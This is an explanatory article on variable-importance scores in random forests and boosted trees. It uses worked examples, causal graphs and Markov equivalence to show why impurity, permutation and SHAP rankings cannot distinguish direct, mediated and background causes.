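# Tree-ensemble variable importance and the difference between direct, mediated and background causes

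## What do importance scores measure, and what makes a cause direct, mediated or background?

Random forests and boosted trees are machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees to predict an outcome from measured variables. Most software for fitting them also produces a variable-importance ranking, which scores each predictor by how much it contributed to the predictions. Researchers in fields such as epidemiology and genomics use these rankings to decide which variables matter, and can easily go on to interpret the top-ranked variables as causes.

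A variable can be a cause in several ways. A direct cause acts on the outcome itself. A mediated cause acts only through another variable in the table. Age and region are often background causes, which influence several of the other predictors and may or may not also affect the outcome directly. An importance ranking gives each variable a single number, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

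### How a tree chooses its splits

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions on the predictors. Every case in a final group, or leaf, gets the same prediction, which is the average outcome in a regression tree and the most common class in a classification tree. The standard procedure, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all the cases, tries every cut point on every predictor, and keeps the cut that makes the outcomes within the two resulting groups most alike. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups become too small or another stopping rule applies.

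"Most alike" needs a measure, which the literature calls impurity. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the variance; for classes it is the Gini index or the entropy. The value of a split at node t is the drop in impurity it brings:

Δi(t) = i(t) − (share of cases going left) × i(left) − (share going right) × i(right)

Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, fitted such a tree to the records of 270 patients with 13 predictors. Of these patients, 44% had heart disease. The best first split was on the result of a thallium stress test, a scan of blood flow to the heart. Heart disease was present in 22% of the patients with a normal result (56% of the total) and 74% of the rest. With the disease coded as 0 or 1, the split reduces the variance from 0.246 to a weighted average of 0.181 across the two groups, a decrease of about 0.07.

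CART's search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best cut available at each node without considering later splits. A split that seems weak now may make a strong one possible later, but CART will not choose it. More importantly for importance scores, a predictor that comes a close second at a node gets no credit there.

### Forests, boosting and the role of K

A single tree is unstable, since slightly changing one observation can alter its whole structure (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*). A random forest reduces this instability by averaging several hundred trees. To make the trees differ, each one is grown on its own bootstrap sample (n cases drawn with replacement from the original n), and only K randomly drawn predictors are candidates at each split. Software often calls K "mtry".

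The reason for limiting the competition is that averaging near-identical trees achieves little. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. Choosing each split from K randomly drawn predictors reduces ρ, the correlation between trees, because a single strong predictor can no longer be used for the top split in every tree. K is usually set to a third of the number of predictors or to the square root of that number.

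K, the number of randomly chosen predictors considered at each node, affects importance scores as well as accuracy. When K equals the total number of predictors, every predictor is considered at every node, and the slightly weaker of two similar variables may never be chosen. When K is 1, the variable to split on is chosen at random. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, study these totally randomized trees and describe what changes once K exceeds 1. Some variables are then rarely or never used for a split because others offer larger drops in impurity, an effect known as masking. An analyst can therefore shift importance from one variable to another by changing K, even when the data stay the same.

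Boosting builds its trees, usually shallow ones, in sequence. In gradient boosting with squared error, the first tree predicts the outcome, and each later tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it. The final prediction is the sum of the trees' predictions, each scaled down by a learning rate. XGBoost, a popular implementation, adds penalties for complexity and can also draw random subsets of the predictors. Predictors also compete for splits within each boosted tree, so masking is a concern here too.

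### Three importance scores

**Impurity importance** adds up the value of the splits that use a variable. For a forest of T trees,

Imp(Xⱼ) = (1/T) × Σ p(t) Δi(t), summed over every node t, in every tree, that splits on Xⱼ

where p(t) is the share of cases that reach the node. In words: it is the total reduction in disorder at the splits on that variable, averaged over the trees. Boosting packages report a close relative under the name "gain". The thallium test's first split involves all the patients, so it contributes its full 0.07 to the tree's score for that variable.

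The measure began as a heuristic, and as late as 2020 Scornet wrote that "we do not even know what this indicator estimates". His results partly answer the question. With unlimited data, the scores in a tree add up to the outcome variance that the tree explains, so dividing them by the total variance of the outcome splits R² among the predictors. If the predictors are independent and their contributions add, each score converges to the variance of that variable's own contribution. There is no single right way to divide the explained variance when predictors are correlated or interact.

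*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which a variable's importance score falls when its effect grows. Fever and cough each occur in half of all patients, independently, and the risk of some disease is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. In a tree that splits on fever first, fever gets credit for 400 units of variance and cough for 800. If the risk rises by 10 for everyone who coughs, cough matters more than before, so CART splits on it first. Cough's credit then falls to 625 and fever's rises to 800, because the two have swapped places in the tree.

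**Permutation importance** ignores the inside of the trees and looks at errors. Where L is the loss (squared error, say), f the fitted model and X̃ⱼ a shuffled copy of the variable,

Perm(Xⱼ) = average of L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, other predictors)) − average of L(Y, f(all predictors intact))

Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a variable's values across cases. The analyst fits the model once and measures its error, preferably on fresh data, then shuffles the variable's column and measures the error again. The score is the increase in error. Because the analyst doesn't refit the model, the score applies to this model and not to the best model one could build without the variable.

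Shuffling a variable breaks its link to the outcome, as intended, but also its links to the other predictors. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where only the second break matters. X₁ and X₂ are identical copies, Y is unrelated to either, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂, which is always zero. Its expected squared error is 1. When X₁ is shuffled, the copies no longer cancel and the error rises to 3, so X₁ has an importance of 2 despite containing no information about Y. A forest is unlikely to fit such a model, but shuffling correlated predictors generally forces a model to predict for combinations of values that hardly ever occur.

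**Mean absolute SHAP value** starts from single predictions. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are the p predictors and the payout is one case's prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when only the variables in the set S are available. Then

φⱼ = (1/p!) × Σ (v(S with j added) − v(S)), summed over all p! orders of revealing the variables, with S the set revealed before j

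and the global score is the average of |φⱼ| over the n cases. In words: it is the typical size of a variable's share in a prediction, averaged over the orders in which the variables could come to light. Take a patient with both fever and cough in the original version of the example. The average risk is 20. Learning of the fever raises it to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80. The reverse order gives the mirror image, so each symptom receives the average of 20 and 40, which is 30, and the two shares account for the whole climb from 20 to 80. In the altered version, where cough has the larger influence, Lundberg and colleagues find that mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance both rank it above fever; gain does not.

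The definition leaves open how to treat the variables outside S. Some implementations average over their overall distribution, others over their distribution given the values of the variables in S, and the two can disagree when predictors are correlated. The formula also omits the true outcome, Y. As Ewald and colleagues note, SHAP summaries depend only on the prediction function. A model that has fitted noise can therefore have SHAP values as large as those of a model that has fitted real signal.

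### Causal graphs

None of these formulas represents causation. To describe causes precisely, researchers draw causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B without acting through any other variable in the graph. A small artificial system can show the main patterns.

X → M → Y ← W

X and W are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. M equals X with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.05 + 0.8M + 0.1W.

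The left-hand part, X → M → Y, is a *chain*. X and Y are associated because X affects M and M affects Y. But the probability that Y = 1 is 0.90 among cases with M = 1 and 0.10 among cases with M = 0, whether X is 0 or 1. Anyone who knows M therefore learns nothing more about Y from X, and we say that M *screens off* X from Y.

In a *fork*, the arrows run outward from a common cause. Pearl (2014) gives an example in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*: if intelligence affects both how long students spend on homework and how well they do on exams, study time and scores will be associated even if studying is useless. Comparing students of equal intelligence removes that part of the association. The middle variable of a fork screens off the outer two, just as it does in a chain, which is one reason association alone cannot determine the direction of the arrows.

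A *collider* is a variable that two arrows point into, like Y in M → Y ← W. M and W are independent in the full data, but they become associated if we keep only the cases with Y = 1. Among those cases, M = 1 in 94% of the ones with W = 0 but only 86% of the ones with W = 1, because when W is absent, M is more likely to be the reason Y is 1. Controlling for a variable can therefore create an association as well as remove one, so controlling for everything in the table is not a safe default. Pearl stresses that this can happen with mediators. If something unmeasured acts on both M and Y, then M is a collider between X and that hidden factor, and adjusting for M produces a spurious association between X and Y.

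### Direct, total and mediated effects

The *total effect* of a variable is the change in the outcome when someone sets the variable to a new value and everything downstream responds. Pearl writes the act of setting as do(X = 1), to keep it apart from merely observing cases where X happens to be 1. For a variable coded 0 or 1,

total effect of X = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

Setting X to 1 makes M equal 1 with probability 0.9, while W still equals 1 with probability 0.5. The probability that Y = 1 is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82. Setting X to 0 makes M equal 1 with probability 0.1, which gives 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.18. The difference is 0.64, the product of X's effect on M (0.8) and M's effect on Y (0.8).

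The *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through the mediators. The simplest way to define it is to hold M fixed while X changes. The formula for Y does not contain X when M is fixed at either value, so the direct effect of X is 0 and its entire effect of 0.64 passes through M. X is therefore a fully mediated cause. The same arithmetic gives 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for M and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 for W. Neither affects Y through a mediator, so their direct and total effects are equal.

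| Variable | Total effect on Y | Direct effect, with M in the graph | Direct effect, with M left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| M | 0.80 | 0.80 | not in the graph |
| W | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When causes interact, the direct effect depends on the level at which the mediator is held. If an outcome needs both the treatment and the mediator, the treatment has no effect when the mediator is held at zero, but it does when the mediator is held high. Pearl calls the effect at a chosen mediator level the controlled direct effect. He also defines a *natural* direct effect, which holds the mediator, for each individual, at the value it would have had without the change in treatment. The two effects are equal in the X, M, W, Y system because the contributions add up without interaction.

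Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If nobody had measured M, the correct graph of the remaining variables would be X → Y ← W, and X would be a direct cause with an effect of 0.64, although nothing in the world would have changed. Similarly, a finer instrument might reveal a step between M and Y that carries the entire effect, and M would then no longer be a direct cause of Y. Pearl remarks that the arrows in his three-variable diagram leave room for millions of unobserved subprocesses. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines a graph of direct causes only relative to a chosen set of variables. *Causality* (2018) gives the example of a decision-maker who believes that ability affects lifetime earnings only through education. On that view, ability is an indirect cause of earnings if a survey asks about education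 and a direct cause if it doesn't.

A *background variable* lies upstream of other predictors. X is an example with no direct arrow to Y, but some background variables do have one. In Pearl's example of gender and hiring, gender may affect hiring indirectly, through unequal education that changes a person's qualifications, and directly, through prejudice in the hiring decision. The distinction matters in practice because gender-blind hiring addresses the direct path, while educational reform addresses the indirect one.

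By design, the X, M, W, Y system has no hidden common causes, which is rarely true of real data. For each of the three predictors, the difference one *observes* in Y therefore equals the difference one would *produce* by intervening. If an importance score is misleading about causes in this system, the reason must be something other than confounding.

### Four questions to bring to a ranking

A variable may be called important because the model uses it, because it predicts the outcome, because it acts on the outcome directly, or because changing it would change the outcome. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make similar distinctions in *Null importance* by asking what it would mean for a variable to be unimportant in each sense. Their counterexamples show that a variable can be important in one sense and unimportant in another.

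Which predictors a model uses is a fact about the fitted function. If X₁ and X₂ are identical and Y equals both, one model can predict with X₂ alone and another with the average of the two. Both predict perfectly, but X₁ matters only in the second. The term "direct effect" can mislead here because some authors use it for a predictor's effect on the *function*. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), the direct effect of X₁ on f = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ is β₁, however strongly the two predictors correlate. That is a sensible quantity, but it is not a direct effect on the outcome, and the paper cautions against a causal interpretation when the model is fitted to observational data.

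A variable can be associated with the outcome in the population either on its own or given other variables. Knowing X alone moves the probability that Y = 1 from 0.18 to 0.82, but knowing X does not change that probability once M is known. Ewald and colleagues call these unconditional and conditional association and point out that no single score can give insight into both. Neither requires the variable to be a cause of the outcome. When Wright and colleagues computed permutation importance for a random forest on the heart-disease data, the highest-scoring variables were the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray), the type of chest pain and the thallium test result. Shuffling the vessel count alone raised the classification error by about 87%. These variables are findings and symptoms that help a doctor recognize the disease, and changing a recorded test result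 would not improve the patient's health.

The two causal questions can also require opposite rankings, in which case no single ranking can answer both. Raskutti and colleagues reduce the problem to a chain in which M equals X and Y equals M. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, yet setting X sets Y. The noisier system above also includes W, which has its own arrow to Y, while X has none. Someone mapping the immediate mechanism of Y should therefore rank W above X. Someone looking for a way to change Y should rank X above W, because altering X shifts Y more than six times as much as altering W.

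## Why can a ranking not reveal causal order even with unlimited data?

Suppose an analyst has enough data to know every probability in the X → M → Y ← W system exactly, and has a model that predicts Y as well as any model can. Sampling error and the details of how trees choose their splits no longer matter. The importance ranking still doesn't show the causal order, because a strong cause can be useless to the best predictor, and graphs with different causal structures can generate exactly the same data.

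### A cause that the best predictor doesn't need

Because M screens off X, the best predictor of Y, 0.05 + 0.8M + 0.1W, does not use X. One way to score a variable is to leave it out, find the best predictor that uses the rest, and see how much the expected squared error rises. With Y coded 0 or 1, the scores are:

| Variable left out | Lowest squared error | Increase | Total effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
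| none | 0.0875 | | |
| X | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.64 |
| M | 0.1451 | 0.0576 | 0.80 |
| W | 0.0900 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |

X has by far the larger effect but scores below W.

The variables that the best predictor needs form the outcome's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of variables that, once known, leaves the rest of the table with nothing to add about the outcome. Many authors call this set the Markov blanket, though *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) notes that some use "blanket" for sets that need not be the smallest. In a causal graph, the boundary consists of the outcome's parents (its direct causes), its children (the variables it directly affects), and the children's other parents. In this system, Y's boundary is M and W.

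Reading the boundary off a graph in this way assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives an example of cancellation. One variable affects another both directly and through a mediator, and the two effects are equal and opposite, so the data show no association between the variables.

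Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that the boundary alone is enough to reach the lowest possible squared error, and that any set of predictors that reaches this minimum must contain the whole boundary. Besides faithfulness, their proof requires that every variable in the boundary shifts the average outcome, not just its spread, and that all combinations of the predictors' values can occur. A fully mediated cause lies outside the boundary unless it also acts on one of the outcome's consequences.

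With limited data, leaving such variables out can even improve predictions. Wan and colleagues ran 3,450 simulated prediction tasks and compared models trained on all variables with those trained only on the true boundary. Training only on the boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method, and by 4% for XGBoost, which already filters out many variables through its choice of splits. An analyst who cares only about accuracy therefore has some reason to drop a variable like X.

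### Reversing one arrow

Other scores do give X credit, as Raskutti and colleagues show for Shapley values that divide a model's accuracy among its predictors. In a chain of three predictors, the first adds nothing once the third is available, but it adds information to sets that lack the later variables, so its average contribution is positive. The same calculation for the explained variance of Y in the coin-flip system gives 0.1088 to M, 0.0512 to X and 0.0025 to W. This ranking matches the order of their total effects, but the match does not mean that the score solves the problem.

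The match depends on the direction of the arrow between X and M. In the graph X ← M → Y ← W, the value of M comes first and X is merely a noisy copy of it. The two graphs can produce identical data:

1. In the chain, X is a fair coin flip and M agrees with it 90% of the time. So P(X = 1, M = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the same way, P(X = 0, M = 0) = 0.45, and the two combinations in which X and M disagree have probability 0.05 each.
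2. Adding up the cases with M = 1 gives P(M = 1) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.
3. Dividing gives P(X = 1 | M = 1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 and P(X = 1 | M = 0) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.
4. Now build the fork from these numbers. Flip a fair coin for M, then let X agree with it 90% of the time. The four combinations of X and M have the same probabilities as before.
5. W is still a separate coin flip, and Y still depends on M and W by the same formula. Multiplying by P(W) and P(Y | M, W) therefore gives the same probability for every combination of the four variables.

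The argument does not depend on the coins being fair. If X equals 1 in only 20% of cases, then M equals 1 in 26%, and a fork with P(X = 1 | M = 1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 and P(X = 1 | M = 0) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03 has the same joint distribution as the chain. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out that this is Bayes' law, since P(X)P(M | X) and P(M)P(X | M) are two ways of writing P(X, M).

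In the fork, setting X does not change M, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 whether someone sets X to 1 or to 0. The total effect of X on Y is therefore zero, compared with 0.64 in the other graph. The *observed* difference in Y between cases with X = 1 and X = 0 is 0.64 in both graphs.

A forest is computed from a table of data and some random numbers, and an importance score is computed from the forest. Since the chain and the fork produce tables with the same probabilities, any given ranking is as likely under the chain as under the fork. This holds for any sample size, any setting of K and any importance score computed from the forest. For example, the Shapley share of X is 0.0512 whether X is a powerful cause or has no effect.

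The same problem arises in mediation analysis, where a standard check is how far the association between X and Y shrinks once the analysis includes M. Here it shrinks from 0.64 to zero, which means that M carries the whole effect of X if the structure is a chain, but is a confounder, a common cause that made X look effective, if it is a fork. According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical and differ only on conceptual grounds.

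### Markov equivalence

Graphs that imply the same independences, both overall and given other variables, are *Markov equivalent*. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked. Without assumptions about the form of the relationships, observational data can at best identify the graph's equivalence class, as *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) explains.

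For X, M and Y alone, the class contains X → M → Y, X ← M → Y and X ← M ← Y. In the third graph, Y causes both predictors and neither affects it. Including W removes that graph from the class. Chickering (2013), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, proves that reversing an arrow A → B gives an equivalent graph exactly when B's parents are A and all of A's parents. X → M meets this condition, but M → Y does not, because W is a parent of Y and not of M.

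So observational data do contain some evidence about direction. Y is a collider between M and W, and no chain or fork through Y produces the same pattern of independences. If there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds, the arrows must run from M and W into Y. Causal discovery algorithms look for patterns of this kind. Only one arrow remains undetermined, but whether X affects Y depends on its direction.

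### When every pair of variables is linked

The argument also holds without screening off. In an invented example, poor sleep and low mood each affect whether someone takes sick leave, and either could plausibly cause the other. Each is present in half of all people, and they agree (both present or both absent) in 90%. The probability of sick leave is 0.1, plus 0.3 for poor sleep, plus 0.5 for low mood. By the same steps as before, a graph with sleep → mood and a graph with mood → sleep fit these numbers equally well.

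| Cause | Direct effect in either graph | Total effect if sleep → mood | Total effect if mood → sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Low mood | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

In the first graph, sleep is the upstream cause and mood is the mediator; in the second, they swap roles. An employer who wants to reduce sick leave would do better to target sleep if the first graph is correct and mood if the second is. A ranking computed from the data can match at most one of these orders, and nothing in the data shows which one is right.

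The direct effects are the same in both graphs because the example assumes that sick leave comes last and that nothing unmeasured affects two of the variables. Without the first assumption, direct effects are uncertain too. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, count six equivalent graphs for three fully linked variables, one for each causal order. In the true model of their worked example, X affects Y with a strength of 0.70 and M with 0.10, while M affects Y with 0.40. The indirect effect of X on Y through M is only 0.04. If Y instead affects M, the same correlations imply that X affects Y with 0.74 and M with −0.55, and that Y affects M with 0.88. The indirect effect, now of X on M through Y, is 0.65.

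Both models fit equally well. Cintron and Thoemmes report that journal reviewers still ask researchers to reverse some arrows and compare the indirect effects, and that the version with the larger effect can easily be the wrong one. Goodness of fit can't determine the causal order either. Chickering notes that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables always reaches the highest possible likelihood, whichever order the arrows follow.

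### High scores without any effect

A variable can also belong to the Markov boundary without causing the outcome. The clearest case is a child, meaning a direct effect of the outcome. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 cases of a system in which Y has two direct causes, K and D, and one effect, H, which is half of Y plus a little noise. Another variable, X, acts on Y through D and has a correlation of 0.92 with it. When Vowels fitted a random forest to all eight predictors, H received nearly all of the impurity importance and SHAP value, while X, K and D received very little. The simulation's noise levels imply that K and D together predict Y about as precisely as H does alone, but H supplies that information in a single variable, which is easier for a tree to use.

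The children's other parents are a stranger case. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading depends on the disease and on the carbohydrates in the meal:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes, and the two are statistically independent, but breakfast affects how a doctor should interpret the glucose reading. At a glucose level of 129, the probability of diabetes is 15% if carbohydrate intake was 60 and about 99% if it was 20, because glucose is a collider, a variable that both breakfast and diabetes affect. The SHAP values for carbohydrates are negative, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes. To correct this, Martin and Haufe propose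 a version of SHAP that takes the causal graph as an input.

A variable can also stand in for a cause that nobody measured. In the fork version of the coin-flip system, X has no effect on Y, but if the column for M is deleted, X is the only remaining source of information about M. Leaving X out then raises the lowest achievable squared error by 0.1024, compared with 0.0025 for W. X therefore scores about 41 times as high as W, the only real cause still in the table. X is now in Y's Markov boundary among the *measured* variables, even though in the full graph it is not a parent of Y, a child of Y or another parent of Y's child.

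### Scores as descriptions of the model

Defenders of importance scores can reply that the scores describe the model and were never meant to describe the world. Vowels agrees that the methods' developers generally present them this way. The reply is correct, though limited. In both the chain and the fork, the best predictor uses M and W and doesn't need X, so a score that reflects this is accurate. Such a score may be all an auditor needs to find out which inputs drive a lender's decisions.

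But making this reply means accepting that the scores don't reveal causal order. The best predictor is the same function in both graphs, so even a perfect description of it can't distinguish them. Vowels objects that researchers in psychology, genetics and epidemiology, himself included in earlier work, still use the scores to learn about the world. Refining the scores won't remove this limit. Martin and Haufe argue that explanation methods without causal input use only the data and a model trained on it, and that causal information generally can't be recovered from observations alone.

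### What breaks the tie

If X happened before M, M did not cause X, so the fork is impossible. The chain is still not certain, because X and M may share a hidden cause. Suppose an unrecorded coin flip completely determines X, and M matches the flip 90% of the time. The data are again identical, even though X comes before M and has no effect on Y.

Cintron and Thoemmes count the possible causal graphs for three linked variables. If each pair can have an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause, there are 25 possible graphs without cycles. Knowing the full time order leaves eight. Narrowing these to one requires also assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

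Intervening on X can distinguish the chain from the fork. If someone sets X at random, then in the chain Y = 1 in 82% of cases with X = 1 and 18% of cases with X = 0, while in the fork it is 50% for both. Raskutti and colleagues give the general result that when chance alone determines a variable's value, the variable is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on the outcome.

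But randomising X does not establish how M and Y are causally related. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss an experiment by Shuman and colleagues (2021), in which participants read about a randomly chosen type of protest (X), rated how constructively disruptive it was (M), and then reported their support for concessions to the protesters (Y). If two variables can be linked by both an arrow and a hidden common cause, there are 109 possible graphs, and randomisation eliminates all but five. Assuming that support did not influence the ratings leaves three. In one of these, the ratings have no effect on support and are associated with it only through a hidden common cause.

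*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that assumptions about functional form and noise can also separate equivalent graphs. Suppose that M is a multiple of X plus independent noise, and that the noise has the same variance as X. M must then vary more than X, so the variable with the smaller variance is the cause. Another approach assumes linear effects with non-normal noise. The regression errors are then independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on the cause.

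Both approaches depend on assumptions that may be false, and a false assumption can lead to the wrong causal direction. Rescaling X and M to equal variances, for example, would remove the information that the first approach relies on. Forests are popular partly because they don't require such assumptions, so their rankings don't use them. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) confirms that observational data can't distinguish equivalent graphs when the variables are categorical and their probabilities are unrestricted, as with the coin flips here.

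## How do trees divide credit between a direct cause and the variables behind it?

The chain and the fork produce the same scores, but those scores depend on how the analyst grows the forest. In the X → M → Y ← W system, X's impurity importance is more than ten times W's when each split considers one randomly chosen variable (K = 1), and zero when each split considers all three (K = 3), even with unlimited data. X helps predict Y only until a tree has split on M, so its score depends on how often trees split on X before M.

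### Information in bits

The theory behind this uses entropy as the measure of impurity:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over the values of Y

Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin, 0.469 for an event with probability 0.9, and 0 for a certainty. The *mutual information* between a predictor and the outcome is the average drop in the outcome's entropy when the predictor becomes known:

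I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, X), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when the variables in the set B are already known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given B.

In the example, Y equals 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning M moves the probability that Y = 1 to 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits, so I(M; Y) = 0.531 bits. Learning X moves it only to 0.82 or 0.18, which leaves 0.680 bits, so I(X; Y) = 0.320 bits. Once M is known, X adds no information about Y, so I(X; Y | M) = 0.

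In a tree, B is the set of variables used in the splits above a node. The impurity drop at that node is the information added by the variable it splits on, given the values of B that lead there.

### Fully random trees

In 2013, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, derived an exact formula for impurity importance when K = 1. Their trees are simpler than those in most software. All variables are categorical, each split creates one branch per value, and every branch continues until it has used all p predictors. With unlimited data and unlimited trees,

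Imp(Xⱼ) = Σₖ [1 / (C(p, k) × (p − k))] × Σ_B I(Xⱼ; Y | B)

Here k runs from 0 to p − 1, B runs over all sets of k other predictors, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from p. A variable's score is thus a weighted average of the information it adds to every possible set of other variables.

Each weight is the probability that a random branch splits on Xⱼ immediately after splitting on a given set of variables. The first k variables on a branch are equally likely to be any of the C(p, k) possible sets. If Xⱼ is not among them, it comes next with probability 1/(p − k). With three predictors, the weight is 1/3 when no other variable is known, 1/6 for each case where one other is known, and 1/3 when both others are known. The information a variable provides alone therefore gets the same weight as the information it adds when all the others are known.

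| What the tree already knows | Weight | M adds | X adds | W adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.007 |
| M | 1/6 | – | 0 | 0.021 |
| X | 1/6 | 0.211 | – | 0.012 |
| W | 1/6 | 0.545 | 0.325 | – |
| both other predictors | 1/3 | 0.220 | 0 | 0.021 |
| **Score at K = 1** | | **0.376** | **0.161** | **0.015** |

For X, the sum is 0.320/3 + 0.325/6 = 0.107 + 0.054 = 0.161. All of it comes from branches that reach X before M, which happens half the time. M's score is lower than the 0.531 bits it supplies alone because part of the credit in those branches has already gone to X.

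The three scores add up to 0.552 bits, which is also the total information the predictors hold about Y. The two totals match because, along each branch, the entropy left after one split is the entropy at the start of the next, so these terms cancel when the drops are added up. Louppe and colleagues prove that the total is the same for any fully grown trees, whatever the value of K. An upstream variable can therefore gain credit only if other variables lose it.

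They also prove that at K = 1 a score is zero if and only if the variable is *irrelevant*, meaning it adds no information about the outcome to any set of other predictors, including the empty set. Adding irrelevant variables to the table does not change the other scores. These properties are attractive, but relevance only concerns information. In the fork, X has no effect on Y, yet it is just as relevant as in the chain and also scores 0.161.

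In *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) extends the formula to other impurity measures, including variance. With variance, however, a variable that changes only the spread of a numerical outcome, not its average, gets a score of zero even though it is informative.

Sutera and colleagues later noticed that the K = 1 formula is a Shapley value that divides up mutual information. With variance in place of entropy, it gives the Shapley shares already calculated for the coin-flip system. A fully random forest therefore produces these shares by splitting on the variables in random order.

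### What changes when variables compete

With K = 2, the forest draws two candidates at each node and splits on the better one. Assume that it draws only from variables not yet used on the branch. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. At the root, the possible pairs are M and X, M and W, and X and W. M wins whenever it is present, so it gets the root split in two thirds of the trees. X gets it in the remaining third.
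2. In trees that start with M, M earns 0.531 bits. Next comes W, which earns 0.021, and finally X, which earns nothing.
3. In trees that start with X, X earns 0.320 bits. M then beats W and earns 0.211, and W earns 0.021.

Averaging gives M a score of ⅔ × 0.531 + ⅓ × 0.211 = 0.424, X a score of ⅓ × 0.320 = 0.107, and W a score of 0.021. With K = 3, M is always a candidate at the root, and the tree always splits on it there.

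| | M | X | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at K = 1 | 0.376 | 0.161 | 0.015 |
| Score at K = 2 | 0.424 | 0.107 | 0.021 |
| Score at K = 3 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Total effect | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ranking matches the order of the total effects at K = 1 and the order of the direct effects at K = 3. An analyst still can't rely on K to select one kind of cause or the other, because the fork produces the same nine scores, and there X has neither a direct nor an indirect effect. Even when the analyst knows that the graph is a chain, the match at K = 3 depends on M being the best single predictor, which a direct cause need not be.

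### Masking

X's score of zero at K = 3 is an example of masking. Louppe and colleagues illustrate masking with a predictor X₁ that determines the outcome perfectly and a predictor X₂ that is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. If the outcome is a fair coin flip and X₂ agrees with X₁ 99% of the time, X₂ alone supplies 0.919 bits of the outcome's 1 bit. At K = 1, X₁ scores 0.540 and X₂ scores 0.460. At K = 2, every tree splits on X₁ at the root, which leaves no uncertainty, so X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0, the same as pure noise would.

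A zero therefore loses its meaning once K exceeds 1. Irrelevant variables still score zero with unlimited data, but so can relevant ones.

Competition also makes the scores depend on columns unrelated to the outcome. Suppose we add a column of random coin flips to the noisy-copy example and leave K at 2. In a third of the trees, the candidates at the root are now X₂ and the coin flips, so the tree splits on X₂ first. The score of X₂ rises from 0 to 0.306, and the score of X₁ falls from 1 to 0.694.

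The same thing happens in the coin-flip system. With K = 3 and one added column of noise, a quarter of the trees don't draw M as a candidate at the root, and they split on X instead. X's score rises from 0 to 0.080, almost four times W's 0.021. The noise column itself scores zero, but adding it reverses the order of X and W. An analyst who fixes K and collects more variables may therefore change the apparent roles of the variables already in the table.

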